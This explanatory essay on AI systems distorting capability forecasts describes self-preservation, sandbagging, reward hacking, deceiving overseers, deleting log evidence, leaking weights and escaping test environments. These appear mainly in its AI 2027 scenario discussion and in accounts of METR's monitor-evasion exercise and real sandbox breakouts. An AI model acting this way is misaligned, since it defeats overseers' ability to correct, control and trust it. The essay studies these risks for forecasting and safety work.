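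An AI system that wanted to change the pace of research could take advantage of this without interfering with any test or experiment, just by persuading people that advanced AI will arrive around a particular date.

### Forecasts as training data

Text about AI might also change AI systems directly, because developers train them on it. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, published in March 2025, the researcher Alexander Turner hypothesized that a model that learns to predict text about powerful AI having bad goals may become more likely to adopt such goals. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that publishing a description of a threat from AI may make the threat more likely.

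The post was a response to an experiment at Anthropic. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues generated one set of documents about a fictional Claude that often cheats and another about a fictional Claude that never does. The documents discussed cheating without giving examples of how to do it. The researchers trained several models on one set or the other, then tested them on tasks meant to elicit cheating.

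The largest model cheated in 4.7% of responses before reading the documents, 9.1% after reading about a cheating Claude, and 3.5% after reading about an honest one. One of the smaller models did not cheat more often after reading the documents about cheating, and Hu and colleagues do not know why. Realistic further training, of the kind that turns a raw model into an assistant, removed the increase in the worst behaviour, such as overwriting the code that grades an answer, but some milder effects remained.

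The increase is small for forecasting purposes. As a rough guide, if the extra 4.4 percentage points of cheating turned failures into apparent successes on tasks near a model's time horizon, and no reviewer noticed, a 50% success rate would become about 54%. Given the slope of GPT-5.4's curve, this would lengthen the measured horizon by about a third of a doubling, or a little over six weeks of progress at METR's 131-day doubling time.

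In that experiment, the models read the documents after their original training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing only the text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. For another, the researchers removed most text about AI. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios on subjects including deception, power-seeking and sandbagging, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action.

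| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios the synthetic documents covered | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary text about AI seems to have made these models choose worse actions, since removing it helped. But adding millions of documents about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six points, and only in scenarios like those in the documents. After further training as an assistant, that model made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. The increase did last when they added the documents near the end of the original training.

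The documents about aligned AI had a much larger effect, and it lasted. After the same further training, and with a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues note that their models were small and that choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world.

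Anthropic found a similar benefit in larger models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude on documents about the principles Anthropic wants it to follow and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The share of test runs in which Claude resorted to blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. They believe Claude had gaps in its safety training and, in those gaps, fell back on expectations from its original training, most likely learned from science fiction. But they added new text without removing the science fiction, so the result does not show that science fiction caused the blackmail.

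Reassuring text also has limits. For *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that described cheating in training as compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find flaws. They hoped this would keep the model from misbehaving in other ways after it learned to cheat, but it did not.

*AI 2027*, whose scenario has an AI system secretly making its successor loyal to itself, is the forecast most open to the charge of being self-fulfilling. *Alignment Pretraining* took one of its test questions from that passage. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replies in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that later training influences a model's values much more than the text it was first trained on, and that one more story is "a drop in the ocean". If this is wrong, AI companies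 could leave such text out of the training data.

The experiments support AI Futures Project's argument about the quantity of text. Tice and colleagues used an average of about 2,800 documents per scenario, far more than one forecast could supply unless many people copied or discussed it. AI Futures Project concedes that if a scenario proved unusually accurate, a later system might recognise itself in it, and the text could then matter more than its length suggests.

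A capability forecast could change its own outcome this way only if text predicting sandbagging or cheating made a later model do it, the behaviour survived further training, and it changed the model's scores enough to shift a trend. The experiments give evidence of an effect on behaviour and mixed evidence that it survives. None of them tested a published capability forecast or measured a change in a trend. Turner himself described self-fulfilling misalignment as still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

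### AI systems as forecasters

An AI system that helps to write a forecast can influence it directly, without needing to react to it afterwards. For the RAND review, the lead researcher supplied outlines, and GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the drafts. People then checked and revised the drafts with the models' help, in dozens of rounds between October and December 2025.

The reviewers found wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist. Some drafts contained outdated information or claims stated more confidently than in the sources. Sarma and colleagues noticed no pattern suggesting that the errors pushed the analysis in one direction, but they remained alert to blind spots the models might share.

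This is some reassurance about false statements, but a draft can also mislead by leaving things out, and a reviewer checking citations is less likely to notice an omission. The RAND review leaves out strategic behaviour by AI systems, but that is only weak evidence of bias in the models, because people chose the scope and human forecasters often leave the subject out too.

In a better test, several models and several people would write drafts from the same outline and sources, and judges who did not know who wrote each draft would record which risks it omitted. If the models omitted risks from AI more often than the people did, but covered other risks equally well, the models' drafts would be biased, whatever the reason.

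Numerical forecasts are easier to test. Researchers could ask a model for the probability that a system will pass some test by a given date, describing the system as the model's own successor in one version of the question and as a rival company's system in the other. If the two answers varied at random, typically differing by 15 percentage points in either direction, the average difference over 100 pairs would have a standard error of 1.5 points. An average difference of five points would then be hard to explain by chance.

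Models could forecast AI progress too late without doing so deliberately. A model's training data end months before anyone uses it, so it may underestimate a fast-moving field even if it has no tendency to favour AI systems. People may make the same mistake for other reasons. A better test would keep the question and the data the same but change what the forecast was for. If a model gave a later date when it believed that an early one would lead to tighter rules, its forecast would depend on the effect it expected to have, which would be evidence of deliberate intervention and not just error.

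Training for accuracy could produce such behaviour even in a model with no interest in AI policy. If developers rewarded a model for low squared error on published forecasts, and those forecasts affected investment, training would favour whichever forecasts made the outcome easiest to predict, as in the example where the false forecast of 0 beats the correct 0.4. Developers can avoid this incentive by training the model only on questions whose answers its forecasts could not have affected, such as past events it has not read about. The incentive would return if they later trained the model on the results of forecasts that people had acted on.

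## Forecasts that include deliberate action, and the record so far

A forecaster who includes deliberate action by AI systems has to say what goals the systems will have, when they will be able to act on them and how people will respond. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, does this in a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors wrote the story one period at a time, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

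### How the numbers and the story fit together

The scenario comes with separate forecasts of computing power, timelines, the speed of takeoff and the goals of AI systems. Lifland described how the team produced them in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The team made the compute forecast early and copied its numbers into the story. For the goals, they listed several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later and mainly explained the team's reasoning, because moving the story's events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

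The takeoff forecast did influence the spacing of the milestones. An AI that can do all of OpenBrain's coding arrives in March 2027, one that surpasses every human AI researcher in August, and superintelligence in December. For each gap, the team estimated how long human researchers would need on their own, then shortened that time to account for AI help. Neither step adjusts for AI systems that withhold effort, so the calculation behind the dates leaves out deliberate action even though the story includes it.

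Lifland mentioned a problem with building a scenario from the most likely events. If something drastic has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about 67%. A forecaster who assumes each month that no AI system will intervene could make the same mistake, and fail to predict an intervention at some point in the three years even though the assumption was right for almost every month.

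### What Agent-4 does to its successor

In the story, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 by September 2027. Each copy is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast. OpenBrain trained Agent-4 mainly to succeed at difficult tasks, and could reward honesty only where it could check the answers. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue AI research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and it understands that OpenBrain wants something else.

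Agent-4 does most of its work as instructed, because OpenBrain would notice if it stopped being useful and would train the behaviour away. It holds back on the small part of alignment research that might expose it, and on capability research that would lead to its replacement. Its main project is designing the next system, Agent-5. OpenBrain expects Agent-5 to follow a written specification of good behaviour, but Agent-4 gives it the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. When people ask about the research, Agent-4 gives needlessly confusing explanations.

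OpenBrain gets warnings, but none of them is conclusive. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, as though the noise had disrupted a deliberate effort to do the work badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover, but the probes raise false alarms, as they did in the 2025 audit of sandbagging models. After an employee leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. A Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

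The two endings split at the committee's vote. In the ending the team found more plausible, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Quick retraining makes the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 finishes Agent-5. By 2030, AI systems control almost everything, and they kill nearly all humans with a biological weapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and spends a few months moving to a safer kind of AI. The new systems turn out to have the intended goals, although OpenBrain cannot be sure of this at the time. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write an ending with a longer slowdown but could not make the international politics believable.

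Agent-4's deception has little effect on when superintelligence arrives. As Lifland recalled, Agent-4 holds back somewhat on capability research to gain time for aligning its successor, but it has little leeway to do so. By then, algorithms are improving about 50 times as fast as they would without AI. If Agent-4 secretly halved the pace from September, superintelligence would arrive around March 2028 instead of December 2027. A forecast of capabilities alone could therefore leave out Agent-4's sabotage and be only a few months wrong, but it would miss the next system's propensities, which decide what happens to everyone in the story.

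Agent-4 stays inside its developer, although writers on AI risk have often imagined that a misaligned system would escape. Lifland explained why. The leading companies control most of the world's AI chips, so an escaped system would fall behind the systems inside them, and it might get caught. If it stays, it can expect people to hand over more and more decisions. Staying also makes the intervention harder for a forecaster to see, because people might notice an escape, whereas biased research looks like ordinary work.

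The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why Agent-4 would succeed right away in aligning its successor if people find alignment so hard. Salib's argument that AI systems will not want to improve themselves depends on the same difficulty. Lifland answered that Agent-4 could put at least 1,000 times as much high-quality thought into the problem as human researchers could. He added that passing on goals a system already has might be easier than replacing them. Filan saw a flaw in the second answer. If Agent-4 wants power for itself and Agent-5 inherits the same goal, Agent-5 will want power for itself and become a rival. In the story, Agent-5 serves Agent-4 instead, so the plot depends mostly on Agent-4 putting in enough thought to solve alignment. If that much thought were not enough, a system in Agent-4's position might do what Salib predicts and obstruct its successor.

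### The difficulty of predicting goals

Lifland thought alignment was probably among the hardest things the team had to predict. In the story, Agent-4 first pursues things such as influence and survival because they help with almost any task, then comes to value them for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this hypothesis a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and the team had no clearly likelier alternative. If the rest of the plot had ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten were right would be 11%. With a 15% chance that the story is also right about Agent-4's goals, the probability of the whole story would be under 2%. Any forecast this detailed will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, so it is more useful for describing how intervention might work than for predicting that it will happen this way.

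Lifland would like a model of AI goals comparable to the models of AI progress. He suggested starting from one training process, listing the goals it could plausibly produce, and estimating how strongly training and testing select among them. A simulation could then go through successive systems, assigning each one its goals, its test results and its developers' beliefs about it. Lifland has worked on a very simple version, in which the chance of alignment depends on how much computing power a company devotes to it and how well the company's leaders make decisions. He doubted that a more elaborate model would help much until somebody could estimate how likely a given system is to be misaligned and how much each safety measure changes that likelihood. Without those estimates, a modeller could easily add deliberate action to the equations but would have to guess the size of its effect.

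### When the systems have rivals

In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026), Steven Veld changes two assumptions of the original story and works out the consequences. In his version, two other American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. He also makes smaller changes, such as slightly easier alignment and more persuasive AI systems, but keeps the same timeline.

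Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may discover its aims, so it plans to escape. It handles much of the company's cybersecurity and lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, the numbers that make up the model. In China, it joins forces with the country's leading system, which is also misaligned, and greatly improves it. Meanwhile, the US government has Agent-4 and a rival company's system test each other's alignment. Agent-4 has already removed the most incriminating evidence from its logs, and it casts suspicion on the other system, so the experts find the results ambiguous. The president has Agent-4 shut down anyway. In November, it leaks its weights across the internet and offers help to the leaders of several dozen countries.

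In this version, Agent-4 changes the pace of development much more. China overtakes the United States within two months because its system receives help, while OpenBrain loses its best model. American intelligence notices China's sudden improvement but doesn't know the cause. A forecaster with the same data would probably attribute it to a research breakthrough.

Agent-4 has similar aims in both stories but behaves very differently because it has a potential ally and expects OpenBrain to catch it. Predicting a system's effect on AI progress would therefore require knowing its aims, who else has advanced AI, and how closely people are watching.

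### A model of cooperative and uncooperative labour

EleutherAI models all the AI labour that goes into building new AI, so it doesn't have to choose a single scenario. It divides this labour into cooperative labour, which helps people oversee and correct later systems, and uncooperative labour, which makes later systems harder to oversee. Each kind tends to produce more of itself, but cooperative labour also produces some uncooperative labour by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Developers find and correct some of the misbehaviour.

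With the modellers' central settings, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that they treat as high risk. It would fall to just under 10% if leakage were halved, if uncooperative systems were about 30% less effective at reproducing their traits, or if detection and correction were three to six times as effective. The modellers consider all of these changes plausible, so the model leaves open whether people will keep control. They also treat all misbehaviour as self-reproducing, though they acknowledge that this is not true today. The uncooperative share would stay small if most misbehaviour continued not to reproduce itself.

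In the median run where control fails, the uncooperative share passes 20% when AI contributes ten times as much labour as people. On a simple exponential trend, this happens about 1.4 years after AI and people contribute equally. In the fastest failures, it takes about five months. Observed misbehaviour usually rises with actual misbehaviour, so evaluators would often get some warning.

The model takes the growth of AI labour as an input, so it does not predict when AI will reach a given capability. An uncooperative share of 25% also does not mean that research loses a quarter of its labour, because a system can be uncooperative in this sense and still work very hard, as Agent-4 does. To turn EleutherAI's result into a forecast date, a modeller would need a separate estimate of how uncooperative systems change the pace of research.

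### Predicting an agent more capable than its forecaster

All of these attempts face the objection that people cannot predict what a system more capable than they are will do. In chess, for example, anyone who could predict every move of a much stronger player could make the same moves and would be just as strong. *AI 2027* compares its guesses about Agent-4's strategy to predicting such a player's moves.

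Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, had answered this objection in 2008. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines the world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player would guess the same next move for either player, but would still be right to expect Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport may be unable to predict a single turn but still be confident of arriving. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves.

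These predictions work because the observer knows the goal. The visitor must know that the friend wants to reach the airport, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. Forecasters will often have good evidence about a system's planning and knowledge, but Lifland gave the goals in his team's own story a probability of only 10% or 20%. Capability forecasts are also largely about timing, and knowing the goal isn't enough to predict that. One can expect Kasparov to win without knowing whether he will need 30 moves or 60.

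Forecasters can still make some predictions without knowing an AI system's goals, because certain steps help with almost any goal. For example, a strategic system would usually benefit from hiding any interference that people would punish. But the effect on the pace of research depends on what the system wants. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by some date without intervention, 80% if a system speeds research up and 30% if a system obstructs it. A forecaster puts the chance of speeding up at 30% and the chance of obstruction at 20%. The overall probability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, which is 60%, the same as without intervention. If the forecaster swaps the chances of speeding up and obstruction, it falls only to 55%. Uncertainty about goals can therefore leave the overall probability almost unchanged, even though the milestone is much more likely if a system speeds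 research up than if it obstructs it.

### Means, motive and opportunity

A forecaster can ask whether today's systems are able to intervene, whether they tend to, and whether safeguards would stop them, without predicting a particular plan. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, does this for one kind of action, the "rogue deployment", in which a group of AI agents runs without human knowledge or permission. METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start one. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

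METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very robust. According to METR, they could not have hidden one of significant size from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

On means, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, the skills Agent-4 relies on. On motive, METR had seen agents deceive people and overreach on hard tasks, but knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

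The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The most advanced models still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so people could monitor it. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but the systems varied in quality. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also had access to the researcher's notes, which correspond to a model's written reasoning, would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

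A forecaster could use such an assessment to estimate q, the probability of intervention. In an invented example, there is a 90% chance that a system has the means to intervene, a 10% chance that it has the motive if it has the means, and a 30% chance that the safeguards fail if it has both. Multiplying these gives a q of 2.7%. If a later system certainly has the means, and the chances of motive and safeguard failure double to 20% and 60%, q rises to 12%. Greater capability could increase all three factors at once, so an estimate for one year's systems may be far too low for the next year's. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

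The probability of a rogue deployment is also a poor estimate of the probability that a system will sandbag or deliberately do poor research. An agent can do its assigned work badly without unauthorised computing power, and every test gives it an opportunity. The main uncertainties are whether the system has a motive to underperform and whether it can make a deliberate failure look unintentional. The motive that METR did observe, a drive to complete tasks or appear to complete them, would lead a system to cheat on a test more often than to fail it on purpose.

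The companies' terms also limit how much outsiders can rely on the assessment. Any company could have withdrawn at any point without the public knowing, and each could remove or anonymise its non-public information. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions. But the companies had no right to approve the public report, so METR had more independence than when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

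### How forecasts have done since early 2025

If AI systems had already distorted progress through deliberate action, forecasts that left it out might have had noticeable errors. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

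| What was forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
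| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors, neither of which involves deliberate action by the AI systems. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster and slower trends, but the faster one continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise when progress is exponential. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so an equal step takes a score from 10% to 20%, not 12%.

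Cheating could account for some of the surprise in test scores and time horizons, because it makes progress look faster. It is a poor explanation for the growth in revenue or for the solution of a famous open mathematics problem. Sandbagging alone would have produced results below what people expected. Some systems may have hidden abilities, in which case the forecasters underestimated real progress by even more than these results suggest.

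*AI 2027* was among the more accurate forecasts, although overall it predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on its numerical measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. By October, Todd reported that the project had updated its estimate to 70 to 90%. The scenario has coding automated in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At the updated pace, this would take about 26 to 33 months, which moves the milestone to between mid-2027 and early 2028. The scenario underestimated revenue, giving the leading company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year.

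The AI Futures Project doesn't attribute the slower pace to the systems either. Part of the gap arose because the team had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research when the story began. More importantly, the team forecast the period graded so far mostly by extending trends. No system in the story works against its developer until Agent-4 appears in September 2027. A good score for 2025 and 2026 is therefore evidence that the trends were well chosen, but not yet evidence for or against the story's predictions about deliberate action.

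Forecasts have also been badly wrong when AI systems were too weak to interfere. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's 2020 report got most of its premises right, but its forecast was about twenty years too late. Errors of that size would hide the effects of most of the interventions described so far, so even an accurate record of missed dates is a poor way to detect those interventions.

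### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. METR had already listed breaking out of such environments as one way agents exceed their permissions. Whether these incidents were deliberate interventions in a forecast depends on why the agents broke out. An agent that does so to find the answers to a test is changing the measurement on purpose, but one that has misunderstood the limits of its task affects the measurement by accident.

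As with GPT-5.6 Sol, the effect on a capability score depends on whether evaluators count such a run as a success or a failure. An agent that escapes by hacking a real system has also demonstrated a minimum level of hacking ability, and sandbagging on a later test doesn't undo that evidence.

The incidents' clearest effect on AI development was OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training after its models had hacked Hugging Face. A pause delays a company's next model by about as long as the pause lasts, unless the company makes up the time, and it delays the field less if competitors continue. Neither Todd nor the AI Futures Project attributes a change in any capability trend to these incidents. The incidents are more useful to forecasters as evidence about q, because they happened outside artificial scenarios and at companies that were trying to contain their agents.

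### What a good record can show

Suppose forecasters have made 20 forecasts without allowing for intervention by the AI systems, and intervention spoiled none of them. If each forecast had a 14% chance of being spoiled, 20 unspoiled forecasts in a row would occur only about 5% of the time, so a statistician might conclude that the true chance is probably lower. But this assumes the chance was the same for every forecast. If only two of the 20 concerned systems able to intervene, the other 18 provide no information about such systems, and by the same reasoning their chance of spoiling a forecast could be as high as 78%. If none of the systems could have intervened, the record sets no limit on that chance.

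Most of the existing record is of this kind. The systems of 2020 could not recognise a test or do research. Those that METR examined in early 2026 could do a lot of research but were still weak at stealth and strategy. Their record is evidence about cheating, which they could do and did. It is much weaker evidence about whether a system with Agent-4's abilities would hold back or steer the design of its successor.

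How quickly forecasters could learn about such systems depends on whether the change is gradual or abrupt. In EleutherAI's model, uncooperative behaviour grows gradually, so each generation's behaviour helps predict the next, and repeated assessments like METR's could reveal a rising trend. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 lies to look good but does not plot against OpenBrain, and Agent-4, which does, replaces it within months. The record available to a forecaster in that world would show no plotting until shortly before the record stopped being useful. Even gradual change might be hard to interpret, because EleutherAI found that for every run of its model in which people keep control, there is another with almost the same observed misbehaviour in which they lose it.
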